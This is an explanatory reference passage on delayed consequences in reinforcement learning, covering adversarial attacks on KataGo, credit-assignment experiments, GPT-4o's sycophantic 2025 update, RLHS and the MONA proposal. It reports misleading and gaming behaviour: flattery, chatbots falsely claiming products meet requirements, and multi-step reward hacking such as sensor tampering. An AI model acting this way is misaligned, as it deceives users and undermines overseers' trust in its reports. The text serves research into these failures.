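Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) describe the attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an attacking program against frozen copies of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, the attacker queried the KataGo network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

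The first successful attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and repeated the training, which produced the *cyclic* attack. This training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker is a poor Go player in general. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and amateurs beat it.

The attacker wins by capturing one very large group. It first places a small group that looks dead, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker placed its inner group from move 20 and began the outer encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189, when the attacker made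 escape impossible. Wang and colleagues suggest that even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move.

KataGo normally looks ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines, and they estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
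|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

In the first two rows, KataGo used the rule against early passing. Without the rule, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, so the rule did not create the weakness. The last figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

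The attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. A Go expert among the researchers learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

### Late detection

Wang and colleagues tracked KataGo's value estimate through its games against the attacker. The estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before the attacker captured the ring. In games the attacker won, the estimate's average error came close to its normal self-play level only in the last 40 to 50 moves. In one game, the estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss.

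The game may have been lost for a while before the estimate falls. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how KataGo stays confident many moves after its position has become hopeless. In one of the expert's games, the ring was already beyond saving at move 189 and had been captured by move 237.

The attacker's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly. Its network had only 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, but it had trained on about a million games of this kind. This suggests that KataGo lacked relevant experience more than computing capacity.

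The delay between KataGo's last mistake and the resulting capture was also short. The researchers took 25 games that KataGo lost with a modest amount of search and 25 that it lost with ten million visits, and counted the moves from its last chance of winning to the fastest possible capture. The averages were 6.4 and 8.4 moves, respectively. Even if KataGo had used a discount factor of 0.99 per move, a loss eight moves away would have kept 92% of its weight. The attacker's preparations are slow, but even a quite short-sighted player would still have had good reason to save the ring at that last chance, if its value estimate had reflected the danger.

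### Why deeper search helps only partly

KataGo uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. At each point it follows the move with the highest score, which in the 2019 version was

score = V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here V is the average value estimate of the positions explored after the move, P is the weight the policy gives the move, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all the alternatives. The second term makes the search give some visits to moves it has neglected.

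The search inherits the network's errors. If the explored lines stop before the capture, V averages estimates that are all based on the ring being safe, so a move to rescue it looks like a wasted turn. Even when some lines reach the capture, the average may barely change at first. If the estimated chance of winning is 0% in 1% of the explored positions and 99% in the rest, V is still 98%. It falls much further only once the search concentrates on the losing lines.

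This resembles the *horizon effect*, which the computer chess researcher Hans Berliner described in 1973. A program that looks six moves ahead cannot detect a loss on move seven. If it detects an earlier loss, it can push that loss past move six by making threats that the opponent must answer, and the danger then seems to have gone. The program may waste several moves or even harm its position without preventing the loss. According to KataGo's documentation, modern self-play programs still make such delaying moves and even learn them in training. The horizon here is how far the program searches before a move, which is separate from any discounting in training.

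To see how much more search would help, the researchers' Go expert selected ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. KataGo ranked a correct move first in two positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. Deeper search reaches positions in which the capture has already happened, and the network's correct evaluations of those positions replace its mistaken estimates.

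However, the attacker in these ten games had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. Later training against up to 131,072 visits produced traps with more moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself. The researchers took five losing positions from games in which KataGo had used a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits instead. It still chose a losing move in all five. Each additional move multiplies the number of possible continuations, so an attacker can offset a large increase in search by making the trap slightly longer.

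Depth can't be the whole explanation, though. In one position where the attacker needed only three moves to complete the capture, KataGo missed the right move with a million visits but found it with 2.5 million. The policy and value estimate had evidently steered the search away from a threat only a few moves away.

The falling win rates in the earlier table also make search look more effective against the attack than it is. The attacker predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those nine it blundered from a winning position. When the researchers had the attacker simulate KataGo's search, it found the correct move in all five.

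### How the network misreads a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested in the forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go*, posting as lightvector, that the network judges a group with something like a walk along its stones, adding up eyes and liberties in every direction until the group ends. On a large ring the walk never ends, so it counts the same liberties several times and the group appears very safe. This method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions from ordinary games, so training puts little pressure on the network to find a better one. Wu had found similar errors in other Go programs a couple of years earlier, before anyone had built an opponent to produce such positions on purpose.

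Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this account by changing the colour of a single stone to break a ring. The change did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group, and it altered the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. A few channels in layer 26 of the network responded strongly to the difference, but did not respond to a similarly small change to a ring that was already broken. These channels may only reflect an error made in earlier layers, but the network clearly reacts to the ring itself.

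### Training on the trap

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The positions included contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The last large network from before the change, using 200 visits, lost all 50 of its test games against the attacker. By May 2023, a newer version won all 50 with only 32 visits.

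The protection did not hold against a retrained attacker. After further training against the improved networks, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring, but near the middle of one side instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97.3% to 55.8%, so in learning to beat the improved networks it had lost some of its ability to beat the older one. Retraining also took more computing power for each gain in win rate than the original attack had, so it remains possible that much more defensive training would make an attack impractical.

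Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's training games played against the latest attacker. The other replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. New cyclic attackers beat all of them in a large share of games:

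| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's added positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's added positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the defender could beat every earlier attacker, and another attacker trained from a different starting point won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But the ninth attacker was still effective, even though it was trained with about a quarter as much computing power as the defender. The new rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. Humans found these differences minor, but the defences did not carry over reliably between variants.

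The transformer result weakens the idea that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play, with its narrow range of opponents, as a likely remaining cause. Combining convolutional and transformer layers may still help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that does this and recognises circular patterns better. The test used positions from the original attacker's games, so it provides little evidence about whether the new network would resist an attacker trained against it.

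Another of the 2024 attackers did not use a ring. It induced KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a board position prevented KataGo from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it was less effective against deeper search.

### A misread shape or a failure to plan

KataGo's defeats fit the fourth cause of slow failure, a situation that training had not covered. Adding examples of the trap to the training stopped the original attacker without changing the value estimate's time horizon. Full-length test games had not exposed the weakness because the usual opponents rarely built such rings. In KataGo's original training run, for instance, a new network had to win at least half of 200 games against its predecessor, which had learned from the same kind of self-play.

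"Not covered" is true only in a fairly narrow sense, however. Large rings occasionally occurred in ordinary games, and the later defences trained on many deliberate examples. Those networks still failed on new variants, so part of the problem is that they generalise poorly from the examples they receive.

Much of the evidence supports the objection that KataGo is misreading a shape and that its failure has little to do with long-term planning. Changing one stone can transform the evaluation, and KataGo can miss a capture only three moves away. The attacker doesn't seem to rely on deep calculation either, since giving it more than 600 visits per move did not improve its results.

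In the cyclic attack, the loss follows the last mistake much sooner than in a *ladder*, a common pattern in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group and the other repeatedly extends it, often for dozens of moves, until the group reaches safety or the edge of the board. Go programs misjudge ladders because the outcome depends on stones far away and many moves ahead. KataGo avoids the problem with a hand-written module that works out the result and passes it to the network.

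The objection is therefore right about KataGo's error, but the attacker's strategy is still slow-acting. KataGo can account for a consequence beyond the reach of its search only through its network's estimates, and those estimates are wrong when the network misreads a shape. In the game described earlier, 115 moves, counting both players' turns, passed between the start of the encirclement and the point of no return. KataGo let the danger grow throughout, although its training had given the final result full weight.

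## Experiments on learning from delayed rewards

KataGo trained on complete games, and its ownership target showed which parts of the board had gone wrong. Most agents have no such help. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the credit assignment problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 about the vast number of internal decisions behind each success. Researchers have since built small tasks in which they can vary the delay, noise or need for memory separately. These tasks help distinguish a failure of credit assignment from the effect of discounting.

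### A key, some apples and a door

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) used a three-phase task called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, but picking it up earns nothing. It then collects apples worth 5 points each. Finally, it reaches a door, which it can open for a further reward only if it took the key. The apple phase in this family of tasks usually lasts 30 seconds, and the agent acts 15 times a second, so about 450 steps separate the key from the door.

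Discounting alone can make this task impossible. At γ = 0.96, one of the settings that Hung and colleagues tried, a reward 450 steps away has about one hundred-millionth the weight of an immediate one. At γ = 0.998 its weight is 0.41, which is large enough to make taking the key worthwhile, so an agent that still doesn't take it must be failing for some other reason.

### How value moves backwards

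Many agents learn their value estimates by *temporal-difference learning*. After each step, the method adjusts the estimate for the state that the agent has just left:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

The term in brackets is the surprise, δₜ, from the account of OpenAI Five's training. The learning rate, α (alpha), is the fraction of the surprise that the method adds to the estimate.

Leaving the apples aside for now, suppose the door is worth 10 points, α is 0.1, γ is 1 and all estimates start at zero. The first time the agent opens the door, the estimate for the last state before it rises from 0 to 1. The other estimates stay at zero because each is updated toward another estimate that is still zero. On the second success, the last estimate rises to 1.9 and the one before it to 0.1. On the third, a little value moves back one more step. Even if the agent takes the key on every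 attempt, the estimate for a state 450 steps before the door needs about 4,500 attempts to reach half its correct value.

A neural network can shorten this process, because changing the estimate for one state also changes it for similar states, but the chain of updates still has to form. Ni and colleagues connect this chain to their credit assignment length, which corresponds to the number of updates that must run back along an attempt before the better action has the higher estimate.

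### Why noise grows with delay

*Monte Carlo* learning avoids the chain by crediting each action with all the reward that actually followed it. After a single success, picking up the key gets credit for the door's reward, but also for the reward from all the apples.

Suppose the agent's apple score varies from one attempt to the next with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the door is still worth 10. An attempt with the key will often score less than an attempt without it. To detect the 10-point difference at two standard errors, the learner needs about 50 attempts of each kind. If the luck in one second of apple-picking is independent of the luck in the next, doubling the length of the apple phase doubles the variance, so the learner needs twice as many attempts to detect the same 10-point difference.

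Hung and colleagues derive the same relationship for methods that adjust the policy directly. With γ = 1,

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ S / (C × variance of the apple rewards + N),

where S is the strength of the average learning signal, N is the noise that would remain without an apple phase, and C does not depend on the rewards.

In a task called Active Visual Match, the agent must find a coloured square in the first phase so that it can choose the matching colour in the last. Between them is a 30-second phase in which it can collect apples. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with a discount factor γ close to 1 learned to look for the square. When each apple was worth 1 point, an agent with γ = 0.998 still learned to look, but more slowly. When each was worth 5 points, which gave the apple rewards a total variance of 630, none of the standard agents learned to look. The delay was the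 same in all three cases, so it cannot explain the failure alone.

### What λ trades off

Generalised advantage estimation, the method OpenAI Five used, lies between these two extremes, and λ sets how quickly the weights on later surprises shrink.

At λ = 0, only the next surprise counts, which keeps out noise from later apples but makes the score only as accurate as the value estimate. At λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel out, leaving the whole observed return minus V(sₜ). Errors in later estimates then have no effect, but every apple adds noise. Lower values of λ therefore reduce noise but add *bias*, a systematic error from relying on value estimates that may be wrong.

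At λ = 0.95, an unexpected reward at the door has a direct weight of about 10⁻¹⁰ at the key. Picking up the key gets credit only after the agent has learned to estimate a higher value once it has the key. Lowering λ changes only how the agent learns, unlike lowering the discount factor γ, which changes what the agent is trying to achieve. With a perfect value estimate, every λ gives the right answer on average.

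### Moving the reward closer to its cause

If delay is the problem, one remedy is to pay the agent earlier. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, do this with a second neural network that reads an attempt from the beginning and predicts, after every step, the total reward for the whole attempt. The new reward for each step is the change in that prediction:

new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1.

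If attempts with the key usually end with 60 points and attempts without it end with 50, the prediction rises by 10 when the agent picks up the key. The agent receives those 10 points immediately. An adjustment at the end makes up for any prediction error, so each attempt keeps its original total. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged.

One of their tests, Trace-Back, resembles the tempting action from the start of this reference. If the agent moves up and then right, it receives −50 on the second move and 150 at the end. Any other pair of opening moves brings 50 on the second move and nothing later. Later moves don't affect the reward. When each attempt lasted ten steps, a standard temporal-difference method with λ = 0.9 needed about 44,000 attempts to learn the better choice, while RUDDER needed about 1,200.

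The gap widened with delay on another artificial task, for which they give the average number of attempts over 100 trials:

| Delay (steps) | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Temporal-difference (Q-learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove that temporal-difference learning can need exponentially many updates as the delay grows. The measured growth was slower. Increasing the delay from 10 to 20 steps multiplied Q-learning's time by 2.6, and increasing it from 20 to 30 multiplied it by only 1.8, whereas exponential growth would have given the same factor both times. Still, Q-learning needed 300,000 attempts for a delay of only 30 steps.

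The advantage was much smaller on 52 Atari video games. RUDDER learned faster than the baseline on 32 of them and finished with a higher score on 29. A 29–23 split could easily be due to chance. The gains were larger on four games the researchers chose for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers warn that the prediction network performs poorly on very long sequences and can create false rewards.

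Other researchers have tried simpler ways to divide up a late reward. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two earlier methods. One gives every step an equal share of the total reward, and the other fits the predicted rewards of randomly chosen steps to that total. Equal shares require no prediction network, but within any one attempt, picking up the key then gets no more credit than a wasted step.

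Hung and colleagues instead used the agent's own memory in their method, *Temporal Value Transport*. The agent records each step and can search these records later. At the door, it can predict the coming reward accurately only by retrieving the memory of whether it took the key. If the retrieval is strong enough, the algorithm reduces the value estimate from the door somewhat and adds it to the reward at the remembered moment. Training then treats picking up the key as if it had been rewarded immediately, and leaves the apples in between out of the calculation.

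Among the agents compared on the main version of Key-to-Door, only the one with value transport learned to take the key reliably. It also solved Active Visual Match with 5-point apples faster than ordinary agents learned the version with worthless apples. However, a simpler agent with γ = 1 and no separate memory store could solve Key-to-Door when the apple rewards varied little. So value transport helped mainly by improving credit assignment, and the larger memory mattered less.

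Value transport also taught an agent to limit a later loss. In a variant called Two Negative Keys, the agent loses 20 points at the end if it takes no key, 10 if it takes the blue one and 1 if it takes the red one. The agent had to experience these losses before it could learn to limit them, just as it had to pick up the original key by chance before it could learn what the key was for. Value transport can also send credit to irrelevant memories, and on one ordinary task the agent performed slightly worse with it than without it.

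### Remembering is not enough

Both Key-to-Door and Active Visual Match may require memory as well as credit assignment, so a failure could come from a weakness in either ability. Ni and colleagues separated the two abilities with two versions of a maze. In the passive version, described earlier, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the end of a corridor and only has to remember it. In the active version, the agent must step back from the starting point to read this information. That step improves its reward only at the end, when it turns the right way instead of guessing.

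The experiments compared *transformers*, the kind of network behind modern language models, with *LSTMs*, an older kind that updates a memory at each step. Transformers solved the passive maze with a memory length of 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. The transformers had enough memory for the task, and their scores showed that they reached the junction, so they had evidently failed to learn the value of the first step. Both networks also did badly on a version of Key-to-Door at a length of 250.

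Besides helping with memory, transformers did better than LSTMs at credit assignment lengths of around 100. Two layers did better than one, but four did no better than two. These were small networks that learned each task from scratch, so a large language model, which has already learned what keys are for, might do much better. But the experiment shows that a longer memory does not guarantee that an agent will learn from a late consequence, even when the consequence is in its training data.

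### The case for a short horizon

A discount factor below 1 is still useful in practice, despite the problems in these examples, because it reduces noise by giving less weight to the rewards that an action is least likely to have caused.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how much looking further ahead hinders learning. Their agent labelled pictures of handwritten digits. Each answer earned 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, and had no effect on the next picture, so a sensible learner would ignore all later rewards. By setting λ = 1 and raising γ, they made the learning method credit each answer with more rewards that it had not caused.

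They set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is their measure of horizon length, and varied h from 1 to 256. (At h = 256, γ is about 0.992 and the effective horizon, as defined earlier, is about 129 steps.) Their theory predicts that

noise in the learning signal ≈ A + B(h + 1/h − 2),

where A is the noise in the task itself and B measures the noise from crediting unrelated rewards. At h = 1 the second term disappears, and at large h it grows in proportion to the horizon. The number of answers needed to reach 99% accuracy followed the predicted straight line fairly closely, except at the shortest horizons, where it sometimes fell as h rose.

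The amount of data needed to look further ahead thus grew steadily, with no sudden limit. But Hilton and colleagues assumed that each step is independent of the last, so their agent never had to discover a useful sequence of actions. In Key-to-Door, an agent that has never taken the key gets no information about the door, however many attempts it makes. The data needed for such tasks could grow much faster.

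A short horizon can also protect an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment from errors in that model. If the model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it will predict 100 steps in a row correctly only 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. A planner that gives distant rewards full weight may therefore choose a plan because of an error in the model. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that when data are limited, planning with a lower γ than the task calls for can produce a better policy. They compare this to overfitting, because a longer horizon allows more possible plans, which makes it easier to find one that looks good only because the model is wrong. With more data, the best planning horizon becomes longer.

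### When the horizon is shorter than the task

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the horizon is too short. Their agents controlled a program solving OneMax, a puzzle in which the program must find a hidden string of n bits and is told after each guess how many bits are right. At each step, the agent chose how many new guesses the program would try, aiming to finish with as few guesses as possible.

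With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. A good policy, derived from theory, takes about 67 steps when n = 50 and about 150 when n = 100. An agent trained with a method called DDQN, which learns a value for each possible action, matched this policy at n = 50 but needed 8% more guesses at n = 100. Raising γ removed the gap:

| Policy | Effective horizon | Guesses per bit, n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
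|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| DDQN, γ = 0.995 | 200 | 5.01 | 5.86 | 6.72 | 7.20 |
| DDQN, γ = 1 | unlimited | 4.93 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| Policy from theory | – | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |

This fits OpenAI Five's gains from longer horizons, but the table shows no sharp threshold where the horizon becomes shorter than the task. Even at n = 50, where the effective horizon exceeded the typical episode, raising γ to 1 reduced the number of guesses by 9%. With γ below 1, rewards lose weight well before the effective horizon ends.

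Nguyen and colleagues also improved the agent without lengthening its horizon. They kept γ at 0.99 and lowered every reward by an amount calculated from the average and spread of the rewards at each problem size. Lower rewards make untried actions look better than familiar ones, which encourages exploration. This agent needed 5.44 guesses per bit at n = 100 and 5.99 at n = 300, slightly fewer than the agent with γ = 1. The original agent had therefore failed partly because it explored too little, which testing only higher discount factors would not have shown.

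*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a popular method that adjusts the policy directly, also did poorly with the higher γ. With the original reward at n = 100, it needed between 6.3 and 6.7 guesses per bit at every γ they tried. The variance of its returns stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but rose steeply with episode length at γ = 1. Lowering λ to reduce the noise did not solve the problem.

### Time limits and average reward

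Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward, in episodes with a fixed time limit. When its observations included the remaining time, it learned to dive forwards at the end for extra distance. The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but rewards lost after the time limit did not count in training, even without discounting (γ = 1).

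Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time remains when the time limit is a real part of the task. The same position can have very different values early and late in an episode, and an agent that doesn't know the time learns an unhelpful average of them. Including the time improved PPO on many of the 19 simulated control tasks they tried. The benefit was greatest at γ = 1, where PPO without this information often became unstable. In one case, PPO without the time learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

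If the deployed agent will keep running past the time limit used in training, the fix is to bootstrap at that limit, as described earlier. With this change, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

This is an impressive result, but it depends on how quickly Hopper's mistakes have visible effects. Two hundred steps last about a second and a half, which is long enough for a bad landing to cause a fall, so the training data include the consequences of bad hops. If a way of hopping slowly wore down a joint until it broke after an hour, the data would not include the break.

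Another approach is to stop discounting and maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited run. Temporal-difference learning then uses the surprise

δₜ = rₜ − r̄ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where r̄ is the agent's running estimate of its average reward. The value estimate now measures how much better or worse than average the future will be from a given state.

This objective handles repeated slow failures well. In the earlier example, the agent acts at every step, gaining 1 immediately and losing 3 after 500 steps. Its long-run average is −2 regardless of the delay, compared with 0 for declining. But if the agent takes the action only once, the average over an unlimited run is zero whether the later loss is 2 or a million. A simple average-reward objective can therefore give no weight to a single disaster from which the agent recovers. The practical problems also remain, because the loss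 must still occur in the training data and the learner must still connect it to its cause.

### What one final score says about 1,000 steps

Language-model agents usually train with γ = 1 and an outcome-only reward, so discounting does not shrink the penalty for an early mistake. But it is hard to work out which step was the mistake. Suppose a coding agent takes 1,000 steps and then passes or fails a set of tests. The result contains at most one *bit* of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question, or a thousandth of a bit per step. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on such agents and found that, in both training and evaluation, a single final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by creating feedback for individual steps.

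A common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. The score for attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts pass, each successful attempt scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The basic method gives every step in an attempt the same score. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat a mistake from a successful attempt, even if it spent the next 50 steps repairing it, and less likely to repeat good steps from a failed attempt. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

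Over many attempts, these errors can average out. A useless step should appear about as often in successes as in failures, while a helpful step should appear more often in successes. But this can take a lot of data. If a choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 200 attempts with the choice and 200 without it. If it raises the chance by only one percentage point, it takes about 20,000 of each. A language model may need fewer attempts at any particular task because it can combine evidence from similar choices in different tasks, but slow failures consist of small effects, which take the most data to detect.

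Step-level methods try to make better comparisons. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) look for states that different attempts reached, such as the same web page, and compare what happened after each action taken there. This removes the effect of differences that arose earlier in the attempts. With the same number of attempts as GRPO, their method improved performance by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and by more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are useful gains from better credit assignment alone. However, the tasks are far shorter than 1,000 steps, and an agent editing a large program may rarely reach exactly the same state twice.

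Better credit assignment also cannot account for a loss that the final score leaves out. Suppose that at step 100 the coding agent copies a block of code instead of reusing an existing function. The tests pass at step 1,000, and the duplicate causes a bug three weeks later. With γ = 1, the passing result counts in full at step 100, so it rewards the copying. RUDDER proves that redistribution keeps the same best policy, because the total reward of every attempt stays the same. If copying code is the best policy under the original score, it is still the best policy after redistribution.

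Training would discourage the copying only if it continued until the bug appeared or if the scorer foresaw the bug. A person or a second model can try to foresee it by judging each step, and some researchers propose training the agent only on an overseer's approval of its next action. Chen and colleagues warn of a risk when the step-by-step judgements in training rest on the same assumptions as later tests. If copied code counts as progress in both, the agent will learn to copy code and will score well on the test.

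## Training on immediate approval: GPT-4o's 2025 update and the MONA proposal

Chat models often learn from ratings that a person or a scoring model gives each answer as soon as it appears. What the user later does with the advice has no effect on the reward. This is the shortest possible horizon, and it makes credit assignment easy because each reward belongs to one answer, but the model learns about later consequences only if the rater foresees them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its chat model GPT-4o after giving such ratings more influence in the update's training. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed an equally short horizon as a safety measure for much more capable agents.

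### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to please users even when it should have disagreed with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

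OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The 2025 update added fresher data, changes to memory, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

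A modest change in weights can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.3 higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and ratings have 30%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.05. If each has 50%, flattery raises it by 0.05, and training starts to encourage it. (These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.)

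Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those results generally looked good too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' favourable response than to the testers' concerns, and later called the launch a mistake.

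The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward signal, so flattery that earned good ratings in training would also have looked like an improvement in the test.

OpenAI's two accounts differ in emphasis. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. In the second, published on 2 May, it put more of the blame on the mix of reward signals and the lack of a sycophancy test. The speed of the withdrawal favours the second explanation, because the flattery became obvious within days and a suitable test of single answers could probably have detected it. A longer horizon would matter more for slower effects, such as growing emotional reliance on the model, but neither account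 reports measurements of those.

### Rating advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether immediate ratings teach a chatbot to give bad advice. In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, while the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television.

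A large language model played the customer, simulated the result of each purchase, and judged which of two chatbots had given better service. With immediate feedback, it made this judgement straight after the conversations. With *partial hindsight*, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. The researchers then trained smaller models on 10,000 of these comparisons. They measured how well the resulting chatbots served customers by a utility score, which was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. For a suitable product,

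utility = lowest price of any suitable product / price paid.

These are the results for one of the models, Llama-2-7B, when the researchers trained it with PPO:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

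Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement. They were almost perfectly satisfied when they bought it. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

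The pattern held in a study where 200 people acted as the customers and the chatbots were based on another model, Llama-3-8B. Immediately after deciding, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. An A/B test that used only the immediate ratings would have slightly favored the worse chatbot.

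Hindsight helps because a chatbot can raise a customer's expectations but cannot improve the product. A simulated outcome helps for the same reason, as long as the simulator ignores the chatbot's claims. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about the outcome. This would explain why even the small model's cruder simulations gave a positive utility.

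Liang and colleagues also calculated how much a limited period of hindsight can miss. Suppose evaluators learn about outcomes for N steps after the conversation, and the reward at each step varies over a range of size D. The error in comparing the long-term value of two chatbots is then at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × D / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and D = 1, this limit falls from 99 when hindsight covers only the first step to about 0.65 when it covers 500 steps. The formula assumes that the outcomes are accurate, which becomes harder to guarantee as N grows. The experiments covered only the first consequence of a single purchase, so they don't establish that a simulator could predict harm that builds up over months.

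Partial hindsight can also leave out important information. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. After buying the $950 model, the customer would have learned that it had adjustable racks but not that the cheaper one did too, and so would have had no reason to give the chatbot a low rating.

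### MONA: one step at a time

Learning from later outcomes is also risky, because an agent may learn to score highly by means that its designers would reject. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a high reward later and neither step would be enough alone. For example, an agent might tamper with a sensor and then exploit the false readings. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward, but they can do so only if they notice it.

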